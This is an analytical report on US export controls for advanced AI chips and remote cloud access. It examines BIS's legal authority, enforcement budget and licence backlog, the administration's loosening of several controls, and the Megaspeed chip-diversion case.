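That argument is strongest for new shipments, where a supplier exports a physical product and knows what the buyer will do with it. It is weaker when a data centre changes its customers after delivery, although the EAR already count a change of end use as an in-country transfer. It looks weakest for the rule's 90-day deadline for existing data centres. WilmerHale point out that the rule does not identify the prohibition these licences would grant relief from, or define the "significant" computing power that triggers the duty.

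No court had ruled on the question by early December, when the rule was about two weeks old. The 2018 Act also makes a challenge harder, because it exempts BIS's export-control work from the statute that usually governs judicial review of federal agencies. A court might first consider the question if BIS tried to penalise a data centre for ignoring the rule and the data centre raised it as a defence.

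If BIS lost in court, the effect would depend on how broad the ruling was. If the court struck down only the parts of the data-centre control that cover existing data centres and later changes of use, BIS could still refuse new shipments, but operators could rent out chips they already had. If the whole control fell, BIS would have to rely on its disputed reading of the 2023 rule, which raises much the same legal question, and on guidance from May 2025. That guidance treats training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of weapons or military-intelligence use, and such use is much harder to prove than a customer's nationality. The older controls on chips, chipmaking tools and deemed exports should survive because they do not rely on any theory about services.

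A court could also set aside the entire November rule. That would remove the licence requirement for the five new destinations, even though BIS's authority to impose it is not in comparable doubt. In principle, it would also undo the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule and restore the export control on model weights, which was never enforced. BIS could avoid that outcome by reissuing the uncontested parts separately. Congress could remove the doubt about authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act, although sponsors would have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January.

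A legal defeat would therefore mainly disable the cloud control, which makes it a narrower shared cause of failure than it appears from the table of authorities. A shortage of staff or money at BIS would affect every restriction the bureau enforces.

### Enforcement capacity

The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that his enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress to increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and its officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65. He also asked for its funding to rise from $122 million in fiscal 2026 to $301 million in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Peters had used almost the same words in February, and added that violators exploit the unit's small size by diverting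 more goods through more complicated networks.

The workload figures support officials' claims that BIS is overstretched, although officials who are asking for money have a reason to make such claims. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS made 1,840 checks on foreign buyers and users in 73 countries during fiscal 2025, and that officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of them. There are 25 of these officers, so each made about 65 checks on average, covering every type of dual-use product. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before BIS decided on a licence, and in the rest officials were looking for goods that had already shipped.

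One of these officers can count the servers in a data centre in an afternoon, but to enforce the November rule they must now find out who rents the servers and who ultimately owns the tenant, which is harder. BIS staff also enforce a ban on Chinese and Russian software in American cars and run the investigations that lead to tariffs on national-security grounds. Kessler says the bureau has begun more than a dozen of these investigations in the current presidential term.

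Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, more than before but less than the administration requested. *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that the administration sought $303 million for the whole bureau and that House appropriators agreed. Senate appropriators offered $211 million, according to *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

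| Whole of BIS, $ million | Requested | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 303 | 303 | 211 | 235 |
| Fiscal 2027 | 450 | 450 | 414 | None by early December |

The enforcement unit fared comparatively well in that settlement. Its funding rose about 40%, from the $87 million Peters gave for fiscal 2025 to the $122 million Kessler reported for 2026. The size of the 2027 enforcement request is less certain than his testimony suggests, because Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* puts it at about $255 million, not $301 million, out of the same $450 million total.

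For fiscal 2027, House appropriators voted 32 to 28 in May for a bill that would give BIS everything it requested, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. A November draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would give it $414.2 million. The two chambers are much closer to each other and to the request than they were a year earlier, so a large increase is plausible.

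By early December, none of the twelve annual spending bills had become law, and a stopgap measure kept agencies at roughly their 2026 funding until 11 December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House was preparing for another stopgap, to 31 March. BIS would then have to run the first months of its remote-access rule largely on the previous year's money. A lapse in funding would be worse. Trapnell (2026) wrote in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that it would be the third of the year. It would disrupt work on the chip, cloud and deemed-export controls at once, because all three draw on the same appropriation.

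### Licence times and staff losses

BIS has also become slower at issuing licences. It took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and it processed 30,500 applications, a fifth fewer than its yearly average between 2019 and 2023. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited these figures in a letter to Kessler and the Commerce Secretary (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Warren is a political opponent of the administration, but most of these figures come from the bureau's annual reports.

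Warren's letter contains another figure of about 20%, for staff losses, but it covers the whole Commerce Department, including the Census Bureau and the National Weather Service. BIS may have lost a larger or smaller share. Warren did not have the bureau's number, and her first request to Kessler was for a count of the people who had left it since January 2025. The figure of 299 enforcement positions doesn't show how many left either, since some positions may be vacant.

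It is also unclear whether missing staff caused the delays. Warren cites press reports that Kessler was holding applications back to review the documents himself. If he was, new employees would not shorten the queue much. In any case, the budget request would do little for licensing. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* notes that BIS justified its request for more money mainly on enforcement grounds and did not mention the backlog. Kessler did ask for 38 more positions in the unit that handles licences, but he said they were for engineers and technical experts who would support enforcement.

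Slow licensing makes the chip control stricter, because exporters may not ship while their applications are pending, though the delay hurts American companies and their customers. Thin enforcement weakens the control, because a shortage of investigators helps people who never apply for a licence. Long licensing delays can also weaken it if they persuade buyers to turn to smugglers.

The November rule will lengthen the queue by adding applications for five more countries and for data centres that already serve Chinese customers. These data centres must hold a licence by 17 February, not just have applied for one. Applications took 62 days on average in 2025, so an operator would have to apply by 17 December, and a new type of case involving Chinese customers could easily take longer. BIS would then have to extend the deadline, grant licences in a hurry or cut off customers before it had read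 the applications.

### Penalties, and the case for one agency

Monetary penalties for export violations rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and Kessler told the committee that administrative penalties in the first half of 2026 were already double the 2025 total. Fines on this scale show that BIS is actively enforcing the rules, and they may deter companies that it never has time to inspect.

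According to the annual report, penalties that BIS imposed itself rose from about $10 million to $108 million. The other $216 million of the total consisted of criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution, which require prosecutors and courts. Most of the $108 million came from one case, in which Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million over chip-design software and hardware supplied to organisations in China on the Entity List. In 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment. Totals that depend so heavily on single cases can also fall quickly. Indictments and arrests, a steadier measure of activity, rose 45%, from 112 to 162.

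Neither of those large cases involved AI chips or rented computing power. BIS has pursued chip smugglers too, and Kessler cited an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. But penalties cover only the violations that BIS detected. The eighteen-fold increase probably reflects some mix of better investigation, a few unusually large defendants and more smuggling.

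Because all of these controls rest on one statute, they also share one scale of penalties. The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Peters complained that this is too low to deter violators, and contrasted it with a limit of about $1.2 million for arms exports. The complaint is weaker for large chip sales, since the fine for a $10 million shipment could reach $20 million. It is stronger for deemed exports, because an employee may receive valuable technology in a conversation, with no sale on which to base a larger fine.

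The strongest argument for concentrating these powers in BIS is that a single evasion scheme can involve several controls. A trader who diverts servers and a data centre that rents them to a Chinese developer may belong to one operation. BIS receives the licence application, the monthly shipment report, the results of the inspection abroad and the data centre's customer records, so it can compare them. It might notice that a supplier has reported sending 2,000 chips to a Malaysian company whose data centre has room for 500. If these records were split between agencies, each agency might see nothing unusual in its own.

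That advantage exists only if someone has time to make the comparison. A busy investigator who closes a shipping case without asking who rented the servers misses the connection, just as two agencies that never spoke would. The 2027 request includes 57 more enforcement analysts whose work would include finding such links, but Congress had not yet funded them by early December.

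## Can one political decision loosen several controls at once?

More investigators would not help if BIS's leaders or the White House decided not to use them. The enforcement unit's budget grew in fiscal 2026, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS began hiring agents and overseas officers. Yet after the first days of the fiscal year in October 2025, BIS added no companies to the Entity List for more than eight months. Because the budget grew, budget cuts cannot explain the pause, though staff turnover and a long government shutdown may explain part of it.

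The pause was one of five ways in which the Trump administration loosened export controls between May 2025 and July 2026.

| Change | What it loosened | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Planned worldwide chip licences, conditions on foreign data centres, licences for model weights | Older chip licences for about 40 countries and for Chinese companies everywhere |
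| Halt in Entity List additions, from October 2025 | New restrictions on named buyers and data-centre operators | Existing listings |
| Suspension of the Affiliates Rule, November 2025 | Restrictions on unlisted companies that listed ones own | Restrictions on the listed companies themselves |
| Case-by-case review, January 2026 | Sales of H200-class chips to China | The licence requirement, and the ban on Nvidia's most advanced chips |
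| New status for the United Arab Emirates, July 2026 | Chip exports to the UAE | Licences for Chinese companies operating there |

None of the five decisions affected visas, trade-secret law or AI companies' security for their model weights. Chip controls appear in every row, and the decision on the AI Diffusion Rule had the widest reach.

### A package that one announcement could stop

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that several news outlets had expected the decision to coincide with President Trump's trip to the Middle East that week, when American companies were seeking to expand their AI investments abroad.

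Industry had objected to the rule since January. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes Ned Finkle, an Nvidia vice-president, complaining that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs. Jason Oxman, who heads a technology trade association, said controls on advanced computing products would fragment supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. These complaints were about hardware. If BIS had issued the control on model weights separately, officials would have had to decide separately whether to drop it, though they might still have dropped it.

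BIS could have treated the parts of the package separately in May 2025, as it did when it formally repealed the rule in November 2026. It then removed the country tiers and the approval programme for trusted data centres but kept two provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One is a licence exception connected with chip manufacturing. The other gives the Advanced Computing Foreign Direct Product Rule worldwide scope, and BIS's jurisdiction over foreign-made chips depends on it. In May 2025, the packaging made it easy to treat the rule as a whole, because nobody had to defend removing each part.

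The promised replacement took 18 months, and Chinese companies apparently kept renting computing power abroad. That trade predated the withdrawal. National Law Review traces the growth of Southeast Asian chip imports to the early 2020s, as BIS tightened its controls on sales to China.

In the meantime, BIS relied partly on a policy statement it published on the day it withdrew the rule. According to Mondaq, BIS warned in the statement that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List if they trained models for Chinese companies that might support weapons or military intelligence. That threat became less credible once BIS stopped adding companies to the list.

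### An ageing list and a suspended ownership rule

The Entity List applies to the parties it names, so until September 2025 a listed company could buy restricted products through a legally separate subsidiary that was not listed. That month, BIS published the Affiliates Rule to extend the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Their stakes are added together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another.

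The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. The United States and China agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), Washington suspended the rule in exchange for Beijing suspending its export restrictions on rare-earth minerals. The rule's one-year suspension began on 10 November.

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments had extended the truce to 10 January 2027. BIS published a matching extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension on 9 November, the day before the rule was due to return. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the bureau gave no substantive reason for the extension. BIS also put off considering the public comments on the rule, so the new date does not appear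 to reflect any judgement about evasion.

Unlike the open-ended decision on the AI Diffusion Rule, this suspension has an expiry date. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the Affiliates Rule returns if BIS does nothing. The rule is therefore less likely to stay suspended forever through neglect, but the November extension shows how easily officials can renew a suspension when the truce requires it.

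The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for advanced AI chips than for other products. The chip rules already cover a listed Chinese company's subsidiaries, because they apply based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Affiliates Rule would add more coverage for products without a headquarters test, and for joint ventures in which listed companies hold half the shares but the ultimate parent is headquartered elsewhere.

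Senator Warren wrote in her July 2026 letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, that BIS had made no new listings since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 in 2023. But she later asked why there had "only been four additions" in 2026. She may have confused listings with the four notices of all kinds that, by her count, BIS had published in the Federal Register that year.

The law firm Miller & Chevalier's record supports her first statement. It lists 143 additions in 2025 (82 in March, 32 in September and 29 in October) and none in the first half of 2026. Warren attributes the 465 figure to the bureau's annual report. That figure covers every country and product, so it does not show how many AI-related listings are missing.

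Her most serious claim is that BIS refused to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, but it rests on press reports that cite unnamed sources. Bessent later spoke on the record about one case. He said that four departments and agencies had wanted to list the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed for months, but "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). If his account is right, a shortage of investigators did not keep that company off the list.

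The halt in new listings and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule make each other worse. When a listed company sets up a new subsidiary, BIS can normally either add the subsidiary by name or rely on the rule. Without either, the subsidiary can buy any product for which the list is the only barrier. The last additions to the list came three weeks before the Busan agreement, so the agreement may have caused both the halt and the suspension, but the timing alone does not prove it.

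### Licences for China and the UAE

Before January 2026, officials reviewed applications to sell H200-class chips to China with a presumption of refusal. The case-by-case policy that replaced it sets conditions on security, testing and production.

Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had requested. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which the Defense Department says both have ties to the Chinese military.

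These were permissions, and far fewer chips may have been delivered. Nvidia described its shipments as limited and said in November that it had stopped them. The approvals were still large compared with the limit of 12 million units of TPP that the government later set on rented computing power. At 15,832 units per H200, and more per AMD chip, the approved hardware totals at least 13.9 billion units, more than 1,100 times that limit. The comparison is rough because the limit applies to each data centre or linked group, not to China as a whole. But a company allowed to buy tens of thousands of chips has less need to rent them, so loosening the chip control also makes the cloud control less effective.

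In July 2026, BIS loosened controls on chip exports to the UAE in a final rule that Miller & Chevalier describe as "enhancing favorable treatment" for the country. Warren wrote that the rule gave G42, an Emirati AI company, licence-free access to advanced chips, but she cites only her own press statement for this. The November rule may have reversed part of the change, if Holland & Knight is right that it newly requires licences for exports to the UAE. Between July and November, any extra chips in Emirati data centres would also have been available to rent under the older, disputed rules on remote access.

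### Failure or policy?

The administration would not call any of this failure. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed to export American hardware, models and software "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and a worldwide licence requirement would have slowed such sales. It suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for access to rare earths. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that, on the day the November rule came out, Trump defended selling chips below the most advanced class as "a good thing, not a bad thing". A BIS spokesperson told the Associated Press that the January rule had added significant national-security requirements for exporters who wanted case-by-case review.

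The administration also appears to have kept its aims towards China when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. It had restricted sales of some higher-end chips to China a month earlier, in April 2025.

The word "failure" fits some of the five changes better than others. An H200 that reaches Alibaba under a valid licence complies with the chip control, because officials changed the standard and then applied it. The AI Diffusion Rule and the Affiliates Rule, by contrast, stopped restricting anyone while their text remained in the regulations. Whether an obstacle disappeared through neglect or by choice makes no difference to a Chinese developer seeking access, but it does affect the remedy, because Congress cannot reverse a deliberate policy by funding more inspectors.

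The claim of deliberate policy is weakest where cabinet members contradict one another. In The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026), Bessent says Trump had made it "very clear" that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100. By then, BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips under its H200 policy. The two chips have the same TPP, but the H200 has more memory, so whether the approvals went against Trump's wishes depends on what he meant by "above". A week later, Bessent said the restrictions on chip sales were adequate.

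### When other departments acted

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is the best evidence that a control can go ahead even when one department is reluctant. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. WilmerHale read this unusual credit as a sign that officials had disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. A few days earlier, the New York Times had reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

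The trade truce did not prevent the rule either. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that BIS released it on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. China's Foreign Ministry said the measures violated understandings between the two countries.

But the intervention came late. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal over the ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, said the controversy had driven the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. He is probably only partly right, because BIS had already planned to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and carry out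 the Action Plan's export-control proposals by the end of September. The scandal may explain the rule's timing and strictness better than its existence.

The Treasury and the National Security Council provided a backup against a reluctant Commerce Secretary, although they still had to act through BIS. They could not do the same against a president who wanted looser controls, because both answer to him. The Treasury also does not always favor stricter controls. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the truce extension that kept the Affiliates Rule suspended.

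Congress does not answer to the president, but so far it has mostly applied pressure. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill never became law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee made the H200 approvals public, but this did not revoke the licences.

The November rule contains both the cloud control and the new chip licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil, so a later decision could suspend them together, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule. The truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule both expire on 10 January 2027. If China makes the remote-access rule part of the talks on another extension, American negotiators could give up parts of the chip and cloud controls in the same deal.

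## What failed together in the Megaspeed case?

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of Bessent's complaint about the Commerce Department, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. US authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China. Chip and cloud controls may both have failed in this case, so it is useful for testing whether they failed for the same reason. Much of the story remains unproven, and prosecutors had not charged the company by late November 2026.

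### From the first inquiry to the Entity List

Alice Huang, who had worked in Chinese banking and investment management, became Megaspeed's controlling shareholder in March 2023. C4ADS, a Washington research group, found this in corporate records, according to the news aggregator Head Topics (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*). Megaspeed was an Nvidia business partner in the Asia-Pacific region. Alice Huang is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

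The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), published on 16 November, gives the official chronology. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers also visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

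Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that no other country had requested the investigation. The ministry learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025, the day of the visit, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. The two governments had apparently investigated the same company for about four months without sharing information.

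Warnings from Congress began that autumn. On 13 October 2025, Senator Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that billions of dollars of American chips had flowed to Megaspeed (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). He called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. BIS had made its last additions to the Entity List four days before the letter.

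In early November 2026, the Financial Times reported a personal relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, and the New York Times reported that US intelligence believed she was a Chinese spy. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. The next day, Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had favoured listing Megaspeed.

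Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring Huang back but reinstated him on 23 November, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. President Trump had called into the board meeting, and Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* quotes him as saying, "I convinced them." Hours after the announcement, Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. Trump oversees both departments investigating Megaspeed. His call makes it harder to assume that their investigations are independent of Nvidia's interests, though it does not show that he interfered.

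### What is still unproven

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. The joint statement refers only to "potential" violations. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement does not identify any charges, the regulations at issue or the items involved.

The spying allegation is also unconfirmed. China calls it "groundless", and Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that his department had not reached a conclusion. Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* reports that two sources told Reuters Alice Huang was probably an intelligence asset, meaning someone who shared information, rather than a fully trained spy. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

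Published figures also disagree on the size of the trade. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites a Bloomberg review of trade records, which found that Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment. The Information reported that Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang had facilitated at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. The first figure covers Megaspeed's purchases, wherever the hardware ended up, while the second covers sales to China that those ties reportedly facilitated.

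Alice Huang's position at Megaspeed is unclear. The Straits Times reports that she was director and managing director from March to November 2023, but according to the American statement she was chief executive in June 2025, and the company says she left on 30 August 2025. Singaporean police warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role. If her formal titles did not match her influence, a supplier that checked only the list of directors could have missed who controlled its customer.

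### Controls in force and controls that did not exist

Investigators are looking at whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies by moving servers to China, or by keeping them in Southeast Asia and renting them out. The public evidence for either is thin. US rules treated the two very differently.

| Safeguard | Position before 19 November 2026 | Position in the Megaspeed case |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to send advanced chips to China | In force | Failed if chips went there without a licence |
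| Licence for companies with a Chinese parent | In force worldwide | Depends on who controlled Megaspeed |
| General licence for chips sent to Singapore or Malaysia | None | Absent |
| General limit on renting chips to Chinese companies | None, apart from disputed 2023 provisions | Absent, or present and unenforced |
| Entity List | Available to Commerce | Unused until 23 November 2026 |
| Nvidia's checks on its customer | In use | Led to a refusal to sell in June 2025, after large purchases |

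The ownership test may have been weak for companies controlled by an individual. It depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and a person has no headquarters. C4ADS identified Megaspeed's controlling shareholder as an individual, so a seller could have concluded that Megaspeed was Singaporean. But if 7Road or another Chinese company was still the real parent, as Cotton's description implies, advanced chips for Megaspeed would have needed a licence wherever they were sent.

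In any case, officials may not have enforced the test strictly. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) cites a source's estimate that Chinese companies acquired hundreds of thousands of units of hardware through foreign subsidiaries. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said BIS had needed to issue its May 2026 guidance on such subsidiaries because it had not been enforcing certain export controls.

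No official has publicly alleged that model weights or controlled technical knowledge leaked in the Megaspeed case. So at most two of the four kinds of control failed, those on chips and cloud access. The spying allegation would involve personnel controls only if Alice Huang turned out to have obtained technology those controls protect.

### A relationship between the supplier and its customer

If the relationship did compromise Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, it was the root cause of a common-cause failure. The coupling factor was that the government relied on Nvidia both to judge whether a buyer was genuine and, under the May 2025 guidance, to notice when a data centre was training models for Chinese companies. A seller with a personal reason not to look closely could fail at both tasks.

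The public evidence for this is weak. Reuters verified photographs of Jensen Huang and Alice Huang together at several events, the earliest from December 2023, but they do not show that anyone at Nvidia waived a check. Nvidia also had an ordinary commercial reason to want a customer that spent billions of dollars. The Information's report directly links the relationship to the sales, so it would matter most if investigators confirmed it.

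Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed while Alice Huang was still there, which suggests that the relationship did not protect the company. But Nvidia stopped about a month after Commerce asked for its sales records, when further sales would have been risky whatever its chief executive wanted. The decision shows that the relationship did not protect Megaspeed from an active federal inquiry, but it is little evidence of whether the relationship mattered before anyone was asking questions.

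Democratic lawmakers are looking into whether Nvidia influenced the investigation itself. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a critical account from a conservative opinion site, says Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, contacted Commerce investigators in August 2025 after they had declined to meet. He told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had led him to believe Nvidia could speak to them. Commerce later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

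If Nvidia's approach caused the pause, one company's influence weakened both the check on the buyer and the investigation meant to catch failures in that check. But the pause may have an innocent explanation, since prosecutors often ask a regulator to step back so that its interviews do not damage a criminal case. Commerce says its agents followed procedure.

Even a proven failure at Nvidia would not fully explain the case, because Megaspeed's managers decided whom to serve and could have rented chips to Chinese companies regardless of who supplied the hardware. If a poor check by Nvidia let Megaspeed obtain chips that it then rented out without checking its customers, the two failures formed a cascade.

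### Commerce's power to list the company

Bessent blames the failure on one department, Commerce. In The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*, he says of the government's powers, "We have all the authorities that we need. They just need to be implemented." Commerce listed Megaspeed on 23 November, 17 months after its own agents had visited the company. It used a power it had held throughout, which supports that part of his account.

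Commerce has not explained the delay, and the joint statement does not mention the Entity List. Commerce might have waited to avoid alerting Megaspeed and so protect the criminal investigation, but the company had known of the American interest since June 2025, when agents interviewed Alice Huang.

The government had also held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to a Reuters report from June cited in the Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The general halt in listings is the likelier reason for Megaspeed's long absence from the list, because it also explains these other delays, which a favour to Alice Huang would not.

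Under the EAR, an interagency committee makes listing decisions, which Bessent's claim that Commerce "has the pen" omits. Commerce chairs the committee, State, Defense and Energy also sit on it, and Treasury takes part where appropriate. The committee can add a company by majority vote. If the departments Bessent named were as united as he says, either nobody forced a vote or Commerce did not carry out the result. Which of these happened matters for reform, because a new voting rule would not help if the obstruction came after the vote.

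Several members of Congress tried to remove the discretion. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, proposed the MEGA Act, which would have imposed licence requirements on Megaspeed immediately and forced a listing decision within 30 days, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), a site that reposts news. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick that his department had "delayed action on repeated national security warnings", which she said began in autumn 2025. After the listing, Ricketts said Commerce still had to explain to Congress why it took so long, according to Townhall (2026).

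This bottleneck cannot explain how Megaspeed originally got its hardware. Nobody has said publicly that another department asked for a listing before Nvidia stopped selling in June 2025. How much the later delay mattered depends on whether Megaspeed could still buy chips. McGuire says it kept buying, and RedState reports that he asked whether Nvidia's ban covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. If he is right, a listing in 2025 might have stopped some sales. Commerce would have had to name the subsidiaries, as it did in November 2026, because the Affiliates Rule was suspended for most of the time in between.

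### Lawful purchases and lawful rentals

Megaspeed may not have broken any export rules. NextShark reports that Megaspeed rented much of its Nvidia equipment to Alibaba. If Megaspeed had no Chinese parent and kept its servers outside China, its purchases and rentals might have been legal under the rules of the time. The case would then show a gap in the rules rather than a failure of the controls.

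The November rule gives an idea of how large that gap was. Even at $100,000 per chip, a deliberately high estimate, $4.6 billion would buy 46,000 chips. If these were all H100s in one data centre, the supplier would now need a licence to let Chinese companies use even 2% of them.

BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 rule complicates this explanation, because the rule may have applied to any data centre where Alibaba used more than half of the computing power. "Much" of Megaspeed's equipment could mean more or less than half, and Alibaba's share could differ between data centres. The listing also cites a "significant risk" of diversion to unauthorised users, which is a lower standard than proof that diversion took place.

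Bloomberg reports that Alibaba owns Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the newly listed companies. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. According to a headline on Head Topics, Indonesian police found empty server racks when they raided a Megaspeed subsidiary. The servers could have been diverted, but it could also be that they were never installed or that the owner moved them lawfully.

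On present evidence, a gap in the rules best explains how Megaspeed could accumulate so much hardware, and the halt in listings best explains why the government took so long to restrict the company. The relationship at Nvidia may have made matters worse, but neither explanation depends on it. The following records could change this assessment.

| Evidence | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers of chips sold, compared with chips now in the racks | Whether Megaspeed moved hardware to China or kept it abroad |
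| Rental contracts and usage records for each data centre | Whether a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power |
| Records of who owned and financed Megaspeed | Whether its chip purchases needed a licence because of a Chinese parent |
| Nvidia's customer checks and internal messages before June 2025 | Whether senior managers overrode staff who had doubts |
| Votes and messages about the proposed listing | Whether Commerce blocked it, and on whose instructions |
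| The Justice Department's request for a pause | Whether prosecutors acted before or after Nvidia's approach, and why |

Serial numbers would be the most informative of these because they could settle whether the chip control failed at all. Contracts are less certain to settle the cloud question because a court might reject BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. Nvidia's messages could reveal a shared cause even if every server were found to be in Malaysia.

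### Safeguards that worked

Commerce says it noticed Megaspeed in 2024 without an outside tip, so its monitoring appears to have worked. The on-site check in June 2025 also let investigators interview the person they most wanted to question. Neither step stopped Megaspeed from using the chips it already had.

Nvidia's refusal to sell, which came 17 months earlier, was a partial backup for the missing Entity List entry. Nvidia did not need the Commerce Department's approval to stop selling, so the backup did not depend on the department's decision whether to list Megaspeed. It probably did depend on the department investigating, because Nvidia acted only after the records request and might otherwise have gone on selling. Its ban may also have missed subsidiaries or servers that Megaspeed bought through other suppliers.

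Singapore's investigation was more independent. CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* reported in March 2025 that it began with an anonymous tip-off, not an American request. But Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police could act only on offences such as false declarations. If a company described its purchases honestly and then rented the chips to a Chinese customer, the police would have no case.

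The investigation also depended on foreign evidence. Singapore's home affairs minister said in 2025 that his government had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked the United States and Malaysia for information. The ministry later said the Americans gave little help, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. In February 2026, police concluded they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, and they returned her passport. She left the same day. The police investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues.

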